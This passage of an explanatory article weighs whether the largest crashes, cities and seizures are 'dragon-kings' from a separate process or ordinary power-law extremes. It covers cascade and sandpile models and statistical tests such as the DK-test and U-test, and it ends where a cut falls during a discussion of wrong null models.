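# Dragon-kings and outliers: whether the largest events in social systems come from the same process as smaller ones

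## The question and the ideas it needs

Many social systems produce many small events and a few enormous ones. Most towns are small, but a handful of cities hold millions of people. Most price falls are slight, but a few ruin investors. Researchers disagree about where the enormous events come from. One view is that a single process produces events of every size, and the largest is an ordinary event that happened to keep growing. The other, which the physicist Didier Sornette has developed since the 1990s, is that a separate process produces some of the largest events. Sornette calls these events dragon-kings and argues that they may be predictable because a different process produces them.

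Researchers have given both answers for the stock-market crash of October 1987. In 1998 the physicists Johansen and Sornette, in *Stock market crashes are outliers*, counted the drawdowns of the Dow Jones Industrial Average between 1900 and 1994. A drawdown is the total fall of a price from a peak to the next trough, however long it takes; in these data the average was about three days. Falls smaller than about 15% followed an exponential curve, on which every additional four or five percentage points made a fall roughly ten times rarer. The three largest falls lay far off the curve. In order of size, they were October 1987, one from the time of the First World War, and 1929. The first two were both at least 28.8%. If the curve also held for large falls, a fall of that size or more would happen about once in 160 centuries, by the more cautious of the paper's two estimates.

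The economist Gabaix (2009), in *Power laws in economics and finance*, takes the opposite view. He reports that the crashes of 1929 and 1987 "do not appear to be outliers" among daily returns, so there may be no need for a special theory of crashes. The disagreement comes partly from what each side counts. Gabaix looks at one-day price changes, while Johansen and Sornette look at whole falls, which can run over several days. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Large Stock Market Price Drawdowns Are Outliers*, agree that the largest daily drops are mostly not outliers. They also compared their data with an exponential curve, whereas Gabaix used a power law, under which very large falls are much less surprising.

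### Power laws

A power law, or Pareto tail, is a rule for how quickly events thin out as they get bigger. Among all events above some size u, the share larger than x is

P(size > x) = (u/x)^α, for x ≥ u.

The number α is the tail exponent. Many physicists, including Sornette, write it as μ, and some authors instead report the exponent of the density, which is α + 1. The rule holds only above the threshold size u, and the fit excludes smaller events.

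Stock returns have a tail exponent of about 3, according to Gabaix. For a typical stock, one standard deviation is a daily move of about 2%, so a move of ten standard deviations is a gain or loss of about 20% in one day. The table compares how rare such moves are under a power law and under the bell curve, or normal distribution, which describes quantities such as adult height.

| Move larger than | Times rarer than a move of 2 standard deviations: power law, α = 3 | The same: bell curve |
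|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 8 | about 700 |
| 10 standard deviations | 125 | about 3 × 10^21 |
| 20 standard deviations | 1,000 | about 8 × 10^86 |

Gabaix points out that with a few thousand stocks on the market, one of them moves by ten standard deviations essentially every week. If stock moves followed a bell curve, nobody would ever see one that large. Johansen and Sornette make a similar comparison for the Dow in *The Nasdaq crash of April 2000*. The index loses 5% in a day about once every two years, whereas a bell curve would produce such a loss about once in a thousand years. Mandelbrot and Taleb call bell-curve randomness mild and the kind that produces extreme moves this often wild.

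The smaller the exponent α, the more the largest events dominate. An event ten times larger is 10^α times rarer, which is a thousand times rarer for stock returns. It is about thirty times rarer for the revenues of top Hollywood films, for which Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, gives an exponent of about 1.5, and less than five times rarer for the energy of earthquakes, which has an exponent near 2/3. When α is below 2, the variance is infinite. When α is below 1, the mean is infinite too, so a single new event can outweigh everything on record and the average of the recorded events never settles down. In real systems a power law holds only over a range of sizes, because there is a limit to how large events can be. The size of the Earth, for example, limits the size of earthquakes.

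The choice of threshold u partly determines how surprising the largest event looks, because the estimate of α changes with u. In one of Sornette's examples, identity-theft losses follow a power law with α of about 0.7 for incidents with more than 70,000 victims.

Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives log P = −α log x + a constant. On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes (a log-log plot), a power law is therefore a straight line with slope −α, while a bell curve bends downward more and more steeply. Researchers long took a straight line as sufficient evidence of a power law. Laherrère and Sornette (1998), in *Stretched exponential distributions in Nature and Economy*, warned against this. Logarithms compress data, and in most laboratory studies that claimed a power law, the largest values on the straight stretch were only about twenty times the smallest. Over so short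 a range, a curved distribution, such as the stretched exponential they proposed, can look straight.

A power law also has no typical size. With α = 3, doubling the size makes an event eight times rarer, whether the doubling is from 2 to 4 or from 200 to 400. Under the bell curve, going from two standard deviations to four makes an event about 700 times rarer, and going from four to eight makes it about 50 billion times rarer. Without numbers on the axes, a stretch of a power-law plot looks the same whether it shows moderate events or gigantic ones. This property, called scale invariance, is the main reason for thinking that one process produces events of all sizes.

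### One process or two

If the proportions are the same at every scale, large events differ from small ones only in size. On this view, a great earthquake is a small earthquake that did not stop. The physicist Per Bak gave the idea its best-known form in his theory of self-organized criticality, in which a system drives itself into a state where one small disturbance can set off a cascade of any size. Because a large event would begin exactly as a small one does, it would have no precursor (a measurable sign that comes before large events but not before small ones). Forecasters could still say how often events of a given size occur, but not which of today's small events will grow.

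A straight line on a log-log plot suggests a single process but doesn't prove it. Several different mechanisms produce power laws, and a mixture of processes can also produce one. *Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) cites work on snow avalanches in which sizes across a whole mountain range may follow a clean power law even though, on individual paths, a few avalanches differ physically from the rest.

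Sornette accepts that a power law describes most events in most of these systems. He claims that in some of them an additional amplifying mechanism switches on at special times and produces events larger than the power law would predict. His clearest illustration is a composite material under load. As the material weakens, tiny cracks give off bursts of sound whose energies follow a power law. The final rupture then releases many times more energy than the largest burst before it. No one doubts that a crack running through the entire sample is a different thing from a microcrack. According to Sornette, European aerospace firms routinely use the acceleration of the sounds before rupture to judge the reliability of composite structures.

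A dragon-king is an event that is an outlier in size and comes from a different process than the other events. "King" refers to royal wealth. In some countries the population's fortunes follow a power law, and the monarch's fortune is far larger than that law predicts. "Dragon" refers to an animal of a completely different kind.

An event is an outlier only relative to a null model, the distribution that the researcher assumes produced all the events. It counts as an outlier if it is larger than the null model makes plausible, so the same event may be ordinary under a different model. In *Endogenous versus Exogenous Crashes in Financial Markets*, Johansen and Sornette counted a fall as an outlier if it did not continue the pattern of the bulk of the data, at least 95% of it, and called this definition "not quite objective". Statistics manuals often treat outliers as errors to remove before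 analysis. Sornette wants to keep and study them, and Mandelbrot and Taleb also object to discarding them, arguing that rare large deviations have too great a cumulative effect to ignore.

Sornette contrasts the dragon-king with the "black swan" of the essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb, which he reads as the one-process view that extreme events follow the same power law as the rest and so cannot be predicted. In the prologue to *The Black Swan*, Taleb (2007) defines a black swan as an event that lies outside regular expectations, has an extreme impact, and attracts explanations afterwards that make it look predictable. This definition does not involve power laws. He lists the crash of 1987 as an example, and uses "gray swan" for extremes that people can partly take into account, such as earthquakes and blockbuster books. Barth and Schreft (2025), in the Federal Reserve paper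 *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, likewise equate black swans with "unknown unknowns".

An event counts as a black swan in Taleb's sense because of what people knew beforehand, and as a dragon-king because of the process that produced it, so the 1987 stock market crash could be both. In the debate over dragon-kings, though, "black swan" usually has Sornette's meaning, an extreme event from the same power law as smaller events.

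The two camps also draw opposite practical lessons. Taleb advises people to adjust to the existence of black swans rather than naïvely try to predict them. Sornette and Ouillon think this attitude is dangerous, because if every catastrophe is a pure surprise, no one is ever responsible for one. This concern may be a good reason to look for dragon-kings, but it isn't evidence that they exist.

### How the idea developed

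The idea started with Paris. Jean Laherrère described a "king effect" in 1996, a joking name that refers to a new king who kills the barons to get rid of competition. In their 1998 paper, he and Sornette ranked French urban areas of more than 100,000 people and found that all of them lay close to one line except Paris, which was far above it. They saw the same effect in the populations of countries, where China and India were the outliers.

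Johansen and Sornette applied the idea to financial markets the same year in their study of the Dow, where they called the great crashes outliers. Sornette later dropped the word because it suggested bad data. His 2009 paper introduced "dragon-king" and collected six cases: city sizes, the rupture of materials, turbulence, financial drawdowns, epileptic seizures and earthquakes. Only two of the six are social systems, and the best-controlled evidence comes from laboratory work on ruptured samples and on rats given a convulsant drug.

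In 2012 the *European Physical Journal* devoted a special volume to the question "From black swans to dragon-kings, is there life beyond power laws?" In the introduction, Sornette and Ouillon answered yes, but they called the field "very delicate and difficult", mainly because extreme events are scarce. They listed earthquakes and floods as cases where the evidence is uncertain.

### The argument in three steps

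The case for any particular dragon-king rests on three claims.

1. **Size.** The largest event departs from the pattern that the rest follow.
2. **Process.** A process different from the one behind the other events made it.
3. **Warning.** That process gives a measurable sign before the event happens.

Size is the easiest to check but can mislead, because a power law can produce large gaps by chance. Sornette and Ouillon report a caution from Ian Main and Mark Naylor, two contributors to the 2012 volume, that the largest event in a sample from a pure power law will sometimes be ten or more times the second largest. The probability that the largest exceeds r times the second largest is r^−α, however many events the sample holds. A tenfold gap therefore occurs in about one sample in five when α is 2/3, one in ten when α is 1, and one in a thousand when α is 3. Such a gap would be startling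 in stock returns but unremarkable in earthquakes, and a formal test has to allow for this.

Even a real departure from the null model does not necessarily point to a different process. The null model may have the wrong shape. This is the obvious objection to the 160-century figure, which depends on extending an exponential curve well past the falls it fits. The data may also be uneven. One study in the 2012 volume combined the yearly floods of the Colorado River from 1921 to 1962 with two older ones, from 1884 and from more than a thousand years ago. The two older floods look far larger than the rest. Sornette and Ouillon attribute this apparent anomaly to mixing records of different lengths, since the largest flood in many centuries should be far larger than the largest in 42 years.

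The process claim can also hold where the size claim does not. Hurricanes work quite differently from ordinary rainstorms, drawing heat from the sea surface to sustain themselves for days or weeks, yet rain events as a whole show no bump above the power law. Sornette and Ouillon are still willing to count hurricanes as dragon-kings. Under this looser definition, a dragon-king need not stand out in size, so a test of sizes can never rule one out.

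Large events may come without warning even when a different process certainly produces them. Sornette and Ouillon describe events that arrive at random and whose size depends only on the size of the system. A forecaster could learn how often such events happen but not when the next one will come. A shock from outside the system also gives little warning, since nothing inside the system builds up to it. Of the three great falls in the Dow, Johansen and Sornette report precursory patterns for 1929 and 1987, but not for the one from the First World War. A warning may also be for something other than the event itself. Sornette writes that his method predicts the end of a market bubble and not the crash, because a bubble can also end in a plateau or a slow decline.

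## How one process makes events of every size, and how another can take over

The one-process view requires a process that can produce events of every size. Researchers have found several, and the simplest can be described with little more than arithmetic.

### Proportional growth with entry and exit

Cities, firms and fortunes tend to grow by percentages. In a year when places grow by 2%, a town of 10,000 adds 200 people and a city of a million adds 20,000. Sornette and Ouillon write this rule, proportional growth or Gibrat's law, as

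dS = μS dt + σS dW.

Here S is the size, dS its change over a short time dt, μ the average growth rate, and σ the strength of the random fluctuations dW. Because S multiplies both terms, the average and spread of percentage growth don't depend on size.

Proportional growth alone produces a lognormal distribution of sizes, not a power law. After many random percentage changes, the logarithm of size follows a bell curve that keeps widening with time. A power law appears once small newcomers keep entering and existing members sometimes vanish.

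A simplified case without random growth shows why. Suppose every member enters at size 1 and doubles each decade, but half of the members disappear each decade. After one decade, half of a group of entrants remain, at size 2. After two decades a quarter remain, at size 4, and after three an eighth remain, at size 8. The share that reaches size x is 1/x, a power law with α = 1. If three quarters disappeared each decade, the share would be 1/x² and α would be 2. The exponent equals 1 whenever disappearances cancel average growth, and Sornette cites proportional growth as the accepted reason city sizes in many countries have an exponent close to 1. In the simplified case, the largest members differ from the rest only in having lasted longer, but when growth is random, they have also grown faster by chance.

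### Cascades

In other systems events trigger further events. A failed power line overloads its neighbors, and an earthquake shifts stress onto nearby faults. Let n, the branching ratio, be the average number of further events that each event triggers directly. The first event counts as one, its direct offspring add n on average, their offspring add n², and so on. The mean size of the whole cascade is therefore

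1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n).

The average cascade size is 10 at n = 0.9 and 100 at n = 0.99, so this 10% increase in n makes it ten times larger.

Sizes vary enormously around the average. The table is based on the assumption that the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution with mean n, as a count of independent chance events does.

| Branching ratio n | Mean cascade | Cascades that end with the first event | Size beyond which cascades thin out exponentially |
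|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | about 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | about 190 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | about 20,000 |

Between the smallest cascades and the limit in the last column, sizes follow a power law with α = 1/2. As n approaches 1, the limit goes to infinity and the power law covers every size. A cascade of five events and a cascade of 10,000 both start with one event that triggers one or two others, and an observer who watched only the first few steps could not tell them apart.

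Seismologists use a version of this process as their benchmark. Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, a chapter for a book on epilepsy, describe a model in which every past earthquake adds to the current rate of earthquakes. Larger earthquakes add more, and the effect fades with time. The magnitude of each new earthquake comes from the same distribution, whatever triggered it. They report estimates that earlier earthquakes trigger between 50% and nearly 100% of all earthquakes. In such a model the triggered share equals n, so these estimates put n for the Earth's crust between 0.5 and just under 1.

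Above n = 1 the sum no longer converges, and some cascades grow until they run short of new members to recruit. At n = 1.1, this happens to about 18% of cascades. The other 82% die out after 11 events on average, much like cascades at n = 0.91. In a population of a million where each member can join only once and the offspring are picked at random, nearly every cascade at n = 1.1 either stops before it reaches a thousand members or spreads to about 176,000.

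### The sandpile

A cascade produces a power law over a wide range only if n is very close to 1, and it is not obvious why n should be that close to 1 in any real system. Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld offered an explanation in 1987 with their sandpile model, the founding example of self-organized criticality. In the model, grains drop one at a time onto the squares of a grid. When a square holds four grains, it topples and passes one to each of its four neighbors, which may topple in turn. Grains that pass over the edge leave the grid.

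The pile adjusts itself until each toppling sets off about one more, without anyone tuning n. If most squares are nearly empty, a toppling rarely sets off another, little sand leaves, and the pile fills up. If most squares are nearly full, topplings spread to the edge and sand drains away. *Dragon kings in self-organized criticality systems* (Mikaberidze, Plaud and D'Souza, 2023) describes the general version as a balance between slow driving, which pushes the system toward instability, and dissipation, which pulls it back in proportion to current activity. On random networks the avalanches have the same exponent as the critical cascade, α = 1/2.

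The result depends on conditions that social systems may not meet. Grains must fall slowly enough that each avalanche finishes before the next grain lands. Overlapping avalanches distort the power law and can produce a bump of very large events.

### Past the critical point

A bump can also come from positive feedback, in which a change speeds up its own continuation. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (Li, Sornette and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a metal bar under a constant pull. As the bar thins, the same force acts on a smaller cross-section, so the stress rises and the bar thins faster. If the rate of thinning grows as the cube of the stress, the bar takes 15/16 of its life to lose the first half of its cross-section and loses the rest in the last 1/16. In theory the stress becomes infinite at a definite moment, but a real bar snaps, and its size limits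 the energy released. Runaway events therefore tend to have a typical size, set by the system, whereas events that follow a power law have none.

Proportional growth can also run away. If large members attract newcomers more than in proportion to their size, a few of them end up with a fixed fraction of the total, however large it becomes. Li and colleagues also list outside shocks, such as the meteorite strike 66 million years ago, among the mechanisms for dragon-kings. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the term was meant to emphasize events produced from within.

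*Self-Organization of Dragon Kings* (Lin, Burghardt and colleagues, 2017) isolates one such mechanism in a model of failures on a network of up to a million nodes. Each node has three links and is either weak or strong, and a weak node fails as soon as one neighbor fails. After each cascade, all the failed nodes recover and a few of the weak ones become strong. Strong nodes slowly decay into weak ones. In one version, strong nodes never fail, so each cascade stays inside a single cluster of weak nodes, and cascade sizes follow a power law up to a cutoff. In the other version, a strong node fails once two of its neighbors have failed. This version also produces a power law, but some of its cascades take down more than 99.9% of the network.

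The extra rule matters only when the first cluster to fail is large. A large cluster is likely to touch some strong node twice, which makes that node fail and lets the failure reach the next cluster. The size of the first cluster therefore predicts very accurately whether a failure will spread to the whole network. The overall share of weak nodes, which might have given advance warning, is usually a poor predictor. In this model, an observer can recognize a dragon-king soon after it starts but can seldom predict when one will occur.

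### Coupling against heterogeneity

Sornette brings many of these cases together in a diagram that he and his colleagues first drew in the 1990s for a model of earthquake faults. The diagram applies to systems of many elements, where each element loads slowly, discharges suddenly at a threshold, and pushes its neighbors toward theirs. Faults and neurons behave this way, and Sornette extends the description to investors. The vertical axis is coupling, or how strongly the elements affect each other. The horizontal axis is heterogeneity, or how much they differ.

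When coupling is weak and the elements are very different, each discharges mostly independently. With stronger coupling or more similar elements, event sizes follow a power law. If coupling rises further, the elements synchronize, as male fireflies in Southeast Asia do when they flash in unison, and large events recur at a characteristic size. Between the power-law and synchronized regimes, Li and colleagues describe a mixture in which a power law coexists with bursts of system-wide activity. They interpret the bursts as the system starting to synchronize but failing to do so fully.

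Simulations reproduce parts of the diagram. In one that Sornette and Ouillon describe, a row of blocks joined by springs is dragged across a rough surface, and the blocks slip in cascades. The cascade sizes follow a power law when the springs are soft, but when they are stiff the entire system sometimes slips at once, far more often than the power law implies. But the diagram gives no values for the boundaries between regimes, which according to Sornette and Osorio depend on the system. A researcher therefore cannot use it to tell which regime a given market or country is in.

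Eguíluz and Zimmermann's *Transmission of Information and Herd Behavior* describes the closest thing to a social version, a market of 10,000 agents who start out unconnected. At each step the model picks one agent at random. With probability a, that agent buys or sells, everyone in the same cluster of linked agents instantly does the same, and the cluster then dissolves. Otherwise the agent forms a link with another random agent, which represents passing on a rumor. The price moves in proportion to the size of the cluster that traded. The herding parameter h = 1/a − 1 is the average number of new links between trades, so at a = 0.01 about 99 rumors spread for every trade.

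At low h, returns follow a power law with an exponential cutoff, and as h rises the power law covers a wider range. Above a critical value of h, clusters as large as the whole market form, and the distribution develops a bump at very large returns. Eguíluz and Zimmermann suggest that the bump may correspond to crashes, but say that no one had reported such a bump in financial data.

The model's returns also have the wrong exponent, with α = 1/2 against about 3 for real stocks. Part of the gap arises because the model assumes that a trade twice as large moves the price twice as far. Sornette and Osorio report that the price change grows only as the order size to the power 0.2 to 0.6, which would raise the model's α to between 0.8 and 2.5. The model shows that herding can produce a bump, but not that real markets ever herd strongly enough to produce one.

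### The experiment on rats

In studies of epileptic seizures, researchers could vary the coupling in living animals. In *Epileptic Seizures*, Osorio, Frei, Sornette and colleagues (2007) compared 16,032 seizures, recorded directly from the brains of 60 patients, with about 82,000 earthquakes in Southern California. The energies of both followed a power law with α of about 2/3. From earthquake models, they predicted that stronger coupling between neurons would add events of a characteristic size. To test this, they gave rats 3-MPA, a convulsant drug that increases the excitatory coupling between neurons.

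Sornette reports that seizure energies followed a power law in 9 rats on a relatively low dose. In 19 rats on the highest tolerable dose, the power law remained, but with a shoulder of large seizures of a characteristic size. Seizures in this group were also roughly periodic, and the distribution of intervals between them peaked at around 13 seconds.

This is better evidence than a size distribution alone, because the researchers changed the coupling and the distribution changed as they had predicted. But the dose was only a proxy for coupling, and they did not vary heterogeneity, so the experiment tested one axis of the diagram. In the high-dose rats, the power law covered only about a hundredfold range of energies. According to the review *Why Brain Criticality Is Clinically Relevant*, researchers have confirmed such shoulders "visually".

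A later paper, *Microscale Neuronal Activity Collectively Drives Chaotic and Inflexible Dynamics at the Macroscale* (Burrows, Diana and colleagues, 2023), supports the same conclusion in another species. The researchers recorded about 10,000 neurons in each of ten zebrafish larvae, first without a drug and then at two doses of a different convulsant. During seizures, brain activity lost the statistical pattern of a critical state. In their simulations, only densely connected networks lost this pattern.

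None of this automatically carries over to societies. Nobody can raise the coupling between investors or states by a known amount, hold everything else fixed and repeat the trial on 28 copies of the system. People also change the system in response to its extremes. Sornette and Osorio give the example of the Glass-Steagall Act, the American banking law that followed the crash of 1929. Anyone who applies the diagram to a social system therefore has to measure coupling independently of the bump. Otherwise they would be using the bump as evidence for the strong coupling that is supposed to explain it.

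Osorio and colleagues applied their result to earthquakes, where it bears on an old dispute. According to the characteristic-earthquake hypothesis, a large fault tends to rupture along its whole length in shocks of similar size, and does so more often than the power law for smaller earthquakes predicts. Supporters find this excess when they count earthquakes in a narrow strip around a mapped fault, but critics answer that it disappears when they count over the whole region. Li and colleagues review both sides. In favor, they cite simulations in which some ruptures stop by themselves, at magnitudes up to about 6 or 6.5, while others continue until a barrier stops them. Against, they cite Parkfield in California, where shocks of magnitude 6 had seemed to recur regularly until the next one came in 2004, more than ten years after the end of the predicted 95% interval. In their own plots, whether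 an earthquake looks like an outlier depends on the choice of data. The 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China, of magnitude 8.0, looks like one in every combination of distance and time span they tried except the widest, 2,000 kilometers and 30 years. They found that no one had yet run a targeted test for dragon-king earthquakes. *Haicheng and Tangshan Earthquakes as potential Dragon-Kings* (2025) has since described one that checks the largest earthquake first and then works downward.

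### From the distribution back to the process

A single process does not always produce a power law, and the event sizes from two processes can combine without forming a bump. Even a large sample of event sizes may therefore not show whether one process or two produced them.

A single rule can produce a bump in the distribution of event sizes. The runaway cascades at n = 1.1 are one example, and Mikaberidze and colleagues found another in self-organized criticality. They simulated an infection on a network of 5,000 nodes. The probability of infection rises by a fixed step before each outbreak and falls during the outbreak in proportion to the number of infected nodes. Outbreak sizes follow a power law with a cutoff when the steps are small and this damping is strong, and a power law plus a bump when the steps are larger or the damping is weaker.

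The bump appears because large steps can carry the probability of infection well past the critical point before an outbreak happens to take hold. That outbreak then continues until it has used up the excess. The step size that separates the two regimes is proportional to the damping raised to the power 2/3. If the damping becomes a thousand times weaker, steps a hundred times smaller are enough to produce the bump.

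Whether these outbreaks come from a different process depends on whether "process" means the system's rule, which stays the same, or its state, which changes. Mikaberidze and colleagues call the outbreaks dragon kings, which makes sense if a process is a regime that a system can enter. A critic who takes a process to be a rule could say that one process produces every outbreak in the simulation. For forecasting, the state matters more than the label, because someone who could measure the probability of infection would know when a giant outbreak was likely.

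In the other direction, many separate causes can add up to a clean power law. Imagine a large number of sites, each with its own kind of accident. At every site accident sizes follow an exponential curve, so each site has a typical size and almost never goes far beyond it. Let the typical size be 1/λ, and let λ vary evenly across the sites between 0 and 1. Pooling all the accidents, the share larger than x is

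P(size > x) = (1 − e^(−x))/x,

which for large x is almost exactly 1/x. About one accident in 10 is larger than 10, and one in 100 is larger than 100. On a log-log plot the pooled record shows a straight line with α = 1, though no site follows a power law and nothing spreads from one site to another. Because power laws have many possible origins, Osorio and colleagues ran the drug experiment and did not rest their case on the match between seizures and earthquakes.

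More detailed records help only in part. In *Mechanisms and pathways of extreme events in partially observed stochastic dynamical systems*, Moser, Chen and Andreou (2026) argue that the mechanisms behind extremes usually cannot be inferred from observations alone, because hidden variables often drive them. In one of their models, the same observed variable can reach extreme values because damping weakens, outside forcing strengthens, or both. They told these routes apart by reconstructing the hidden variables from the observed ones, which required the model's equations. Nobody has such equations for a city or a war, so evidence for a separate process has to come from the history of the particular case, such as what made one city grow or who was selling during a crash.

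## Testing whether the largest event is an outlier

The probability of a given gap between the two largest events depends on α. Researchers usually have to estimate α from the same few dozen events they are testing, and the suspected outlier can distort the estimate. *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions* (Pisarenko and Sornette, 2011) proposes two tests for this situation, the DK-test (for "dragon-king") and the U-test.

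### The DK-test

The test starts by taking logarithms, which turn a power law into an exponential distribution. Suppose X follows a power law above the threshold u, and let Y = ln(X/u). Then Y is larger than y exactly when X is larger than u·e^y, so

P(Y > y) = e^(−αy).

The average of Y is 1/α.

An exponential distribution is memoryless. Among the events that pass a given level, the further distance they go has the same distribution as the distance from the threshold. Now rank the n log sizes from Y₁, the largest, down to Yₙ, and climb from the threshold. With n events above it, the distance up to the smallest one averages 1/(nα). From there n − 1 events remain, and the distance to the next averages 1/((n − 1)α). Only one event remains above the second largest, so the top gap averages 1/α. Multiplying each gap by the rank of the event at its upper end cancels the differences:

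z_k = k(Y_k − Y_(k+1)), where Y_(n+1) = 0.

All the z values are independent, and all have the same exponential distribution with mean 1/α.

To test whether the r largest events are outliers, Pisarenko and Sornette divide the average of the top r values of z by the average of the rest:

T = [(z₁ + … + z_r)/r] / [(z_(r+1) + … + z_n)/(n − r)].

A change in α stretches the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so α drops out. Under a pure power law, T follows a standard distribution, the F distribution with 2r and 2(n − r) degrees of freedom. The p-value is the probability that a pure power law would give a ratio at least as large as the observed one. For a single suspect it has a simple form:

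p = (1 + T/(n − 1))^−(n − 1).

Here is the calculation for six events above a threshold of 1.

| Rank | Size | Log of size | Gap to the next | Rank × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 4.09 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.08 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.61 | 0.51 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.41 | 1.62 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 1.44 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 2.43 |

The last five values average 1.59, so T = 2.01/1.59 = 1.26 and p = 0.32. An event 7.5 times as large as the second-largest is therefore ordinary in this sample. If the largest event were 600 instead of 60, p would fall only to 0.11, and at 1,000 it would be 0.09. Pisarenko and Sornette count p below 0.10 as evidence of a dragon-king, so the largest event would have to be about 105 times the second-largest to qualify.

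The threshold is this high partly because the lower five events imply a very heavy tail, with an α of about 0.63. Even if that value were known exactly, the top event would need to be 39 times the size of the second to count as an outlier. Uncertainty raises the threshold further, because five gaps are too few to estimate α well. With 30 events and an estimated α of 3, a top event 2.2 times the size of the second would be enough.

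A level of 0.10 is lenient, since one pure power-law sample in ten would fall below it by chance. Pisarenko and Sornette also recommend using only the top 20 or 30 events, because the test multiplies the tiny gaps between smaller events by large ranks, which magnifies small irregularities. They interpret p above 0.90 as a sign of "negative dragon-kings", meaning that the largest events are too close together for a power law.

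### The U-test

The DK-test uses the gaps between event sizes, while the U-test uses how far out each event lies in the fitted distribution. The analyst picks a threshold and a number of suspects r, fits α to the remaining events by maximum likelihood, and computes for each event the share F of the fitted distribution that lies below it. If the fitted law is right, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the largest of n shares is below y with probability yⁿ. Engineers also use this rule to screen storm records, as in *Extreme Value Analysis of Wave Heights*. The p-value of the largest event is therefore 1 − Fⁿ, and a similar formula covers the lower ranks.

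In the six-event example, the U-test gives p = 0.38 when the largest event is 60, 0.103 when it is 600, and 0.08 when it is 1,000. These p-values are approximate because the calculation treats the fitted α as the true value, which matters most in small samples.

### When outliers hide each other

Both tests need a value for r, and a wrong value can mislead in either direction. Suppose the six sizes are 1,000, 900, 5, 3, 2 and 1.5. The top two are far larger than the rest, but if the analyst suspects only the largest, the DK-test gives p = 0.97. This is because the gap between 1,000 and 900 is small, and the much larger gap below 900 goes into the denominator. Testing the top two together gives p = 0.09. This effect, in which one outlier conceals another, is called masking.

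Swamping, the opposite of masking, occurs when an extreme event makes an ordinary one look like an outlier. Suppose the sizes are 100,000, 8, 5, 3, 2 and 1.5. Only the first is unusual, but testing the top two together gives p = 0.09, so an analyst using a threshold of 0.1 would count 8 as a second dragon-king.

In *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, Wheatley and Sornette (2015) compared the DK-test with several alternatives, most of which belong to three procedures. They found the DK-test badly prone to both errors.

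- **Block test.** The analyst fixes r in advance and tests the top r events together, so the answer is either r outliers or none.
- **Inward test.** The analyst tests the largest event, removes it if the test identifies it as an outlier, and goes on to the next largest, stopping at the first event that passes as ordinary.
- **Outward test.** The analyst sets a maximum number of suspects, removes all of them except the smallest, and tests that one. If it looks ordinary, the analyst puts it back and tests the next larger one. At the first event that fails, that event and everything above it count as outliers.

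The outward test guards against masking because the analyst leaves out the larger suspects when testing a smaller one. But each step adds another chance of a false alarm, so each test has to be stricter. With 50 events and up to ten suspects, Wheatley and Sornette had to run one version at a level of 0.018 per test to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 0.1. The inward test needs no correction, since it can give a false alarm only if its first test does.

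The weakness of the inward test is masking, which Wheatley and Sornette reduced by changing the statistic. A standard statistic divides the largest log size by the sum of all the log sizes. Their "robust" version leaves the top m events out of that sum, where m is the largest number of outliers the analyst is prepared to suspect, so that a second outlier can't inflate it. For the sample with 1,000 and 900 at the top, the standard statistic gives p = 0.48 and the robust one, with m = 2, gives 0.21. That is an improvement, but four ordinary events are too few to settle whether the top two are outliers. Wheatley and Sornette estimated the null distribution by simulating 50,000 samples. Sornette and Wei (2026) have since derived it mathematically in *Multiple outlier detection in samples with exponential & Pareto tails*.

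Their other proposal is a mixture model, which assumes that most log sizes come from an exponential distribution and a few from a bell curve somewhere along the axis. Fitting the model gives estimates of the bell curve's position, width and weight, and a likelihood-ratio test compares the fit with that of the exponential alone. The model gives each event a probability of coming from the bell curve, so the analyst does not have to choose r. However, it can also pick out a cluster well inside the range of ordinary events, so a significant result does not by itself mean that the cluster is extreme.

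Wheatley and Sornette tried these methods on 5,000 simulated samples of 50 log sizes for each of four situations. The table shows how often each method reported outliers at a nominal level of 0.1.

| What the sample contained | Inward test, robust statistic | Outward test, standard statistic | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 10% | 11% | 14% |
| One outlier, far out | 64% | 30% | 9% |
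| Five outliers in a tight cluster | 4% | 91% | 95% |
| Five scattered outliers | 95% | 96% | 63% |

If α is 1, the single outlier is about 1,100 times the threshold, while the largest of 50 ordinary events is typically about 70 times. The inward test still missed the outlier in about a third of samples. It almost never found the cluster, because each of the five events was only about 150 times the threshold, which is strange for five events together but not for one. The mixture model found the cluster easily but did badly on the single outlier, which doesn't look like a bell curve.

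When there were no outliers, a false alarm from the inward test typically flagged one event as an outlier, while one from the outward test typically flagged six.

Wheatley and Sornette conclude that the analyst should choose the test to suit the kind of outlier suspected. This is a sensible way to gain statistical power, but an analyst who has already looked at the plot knows which test is likely to find an outlier, and the p-value does not account for that.

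### Confidence bands

Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, took a different approach that works with any null model. They plot the share of events larger than each size x, fit a curve to part of the tail, and draw a band around the curve showing how far chance could move the observed share. If the fitted curve gives a share q for events larger than x, the 95% band in a sample of n is

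q ± 1.96·√(q(1 − q)/n).

An event outside the band around the fitted law is a candidate dragon-king. Suppose the fitted law predicts four events beyond some size in a sample of 1,000. The band then runs from roughly zero to eight events, so even twice the predicted number would lie close to its edge.

Janczura and Weron fit the curve to the top 10% of observations, excluding the top 1% so that suspected outliers don't distort it. Their formula uses a normal approximation, which works well when the expected count is large but poorly for the very largest events. Weron (2012), in slides for a talk on the method, also lists an exact version. *Signatures of criticality in turning avalanches of schooling fish* (2023) describes a variant based on the binomial distribution, which does not need the approximation.

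The band is also pointwise, meaning that at any one size chosen in advance, the observed share falls outside a 95% band in 5% of samples. An analyst who scans the whole tail for any point outside the band has many more chances to find one. Janczura and Weron note that a band that holds at every point at once would have to be wider.

### When the null model is wrong

Wheatley and Sornette measured how often a null model of the wrong shape makes ordinary events look like outliers. They drew 30 points from a Weibull (stretched exponential) distribution, added no outliers, and tested the three largest as a block against an exponential null model at a nominal level of 0.1.

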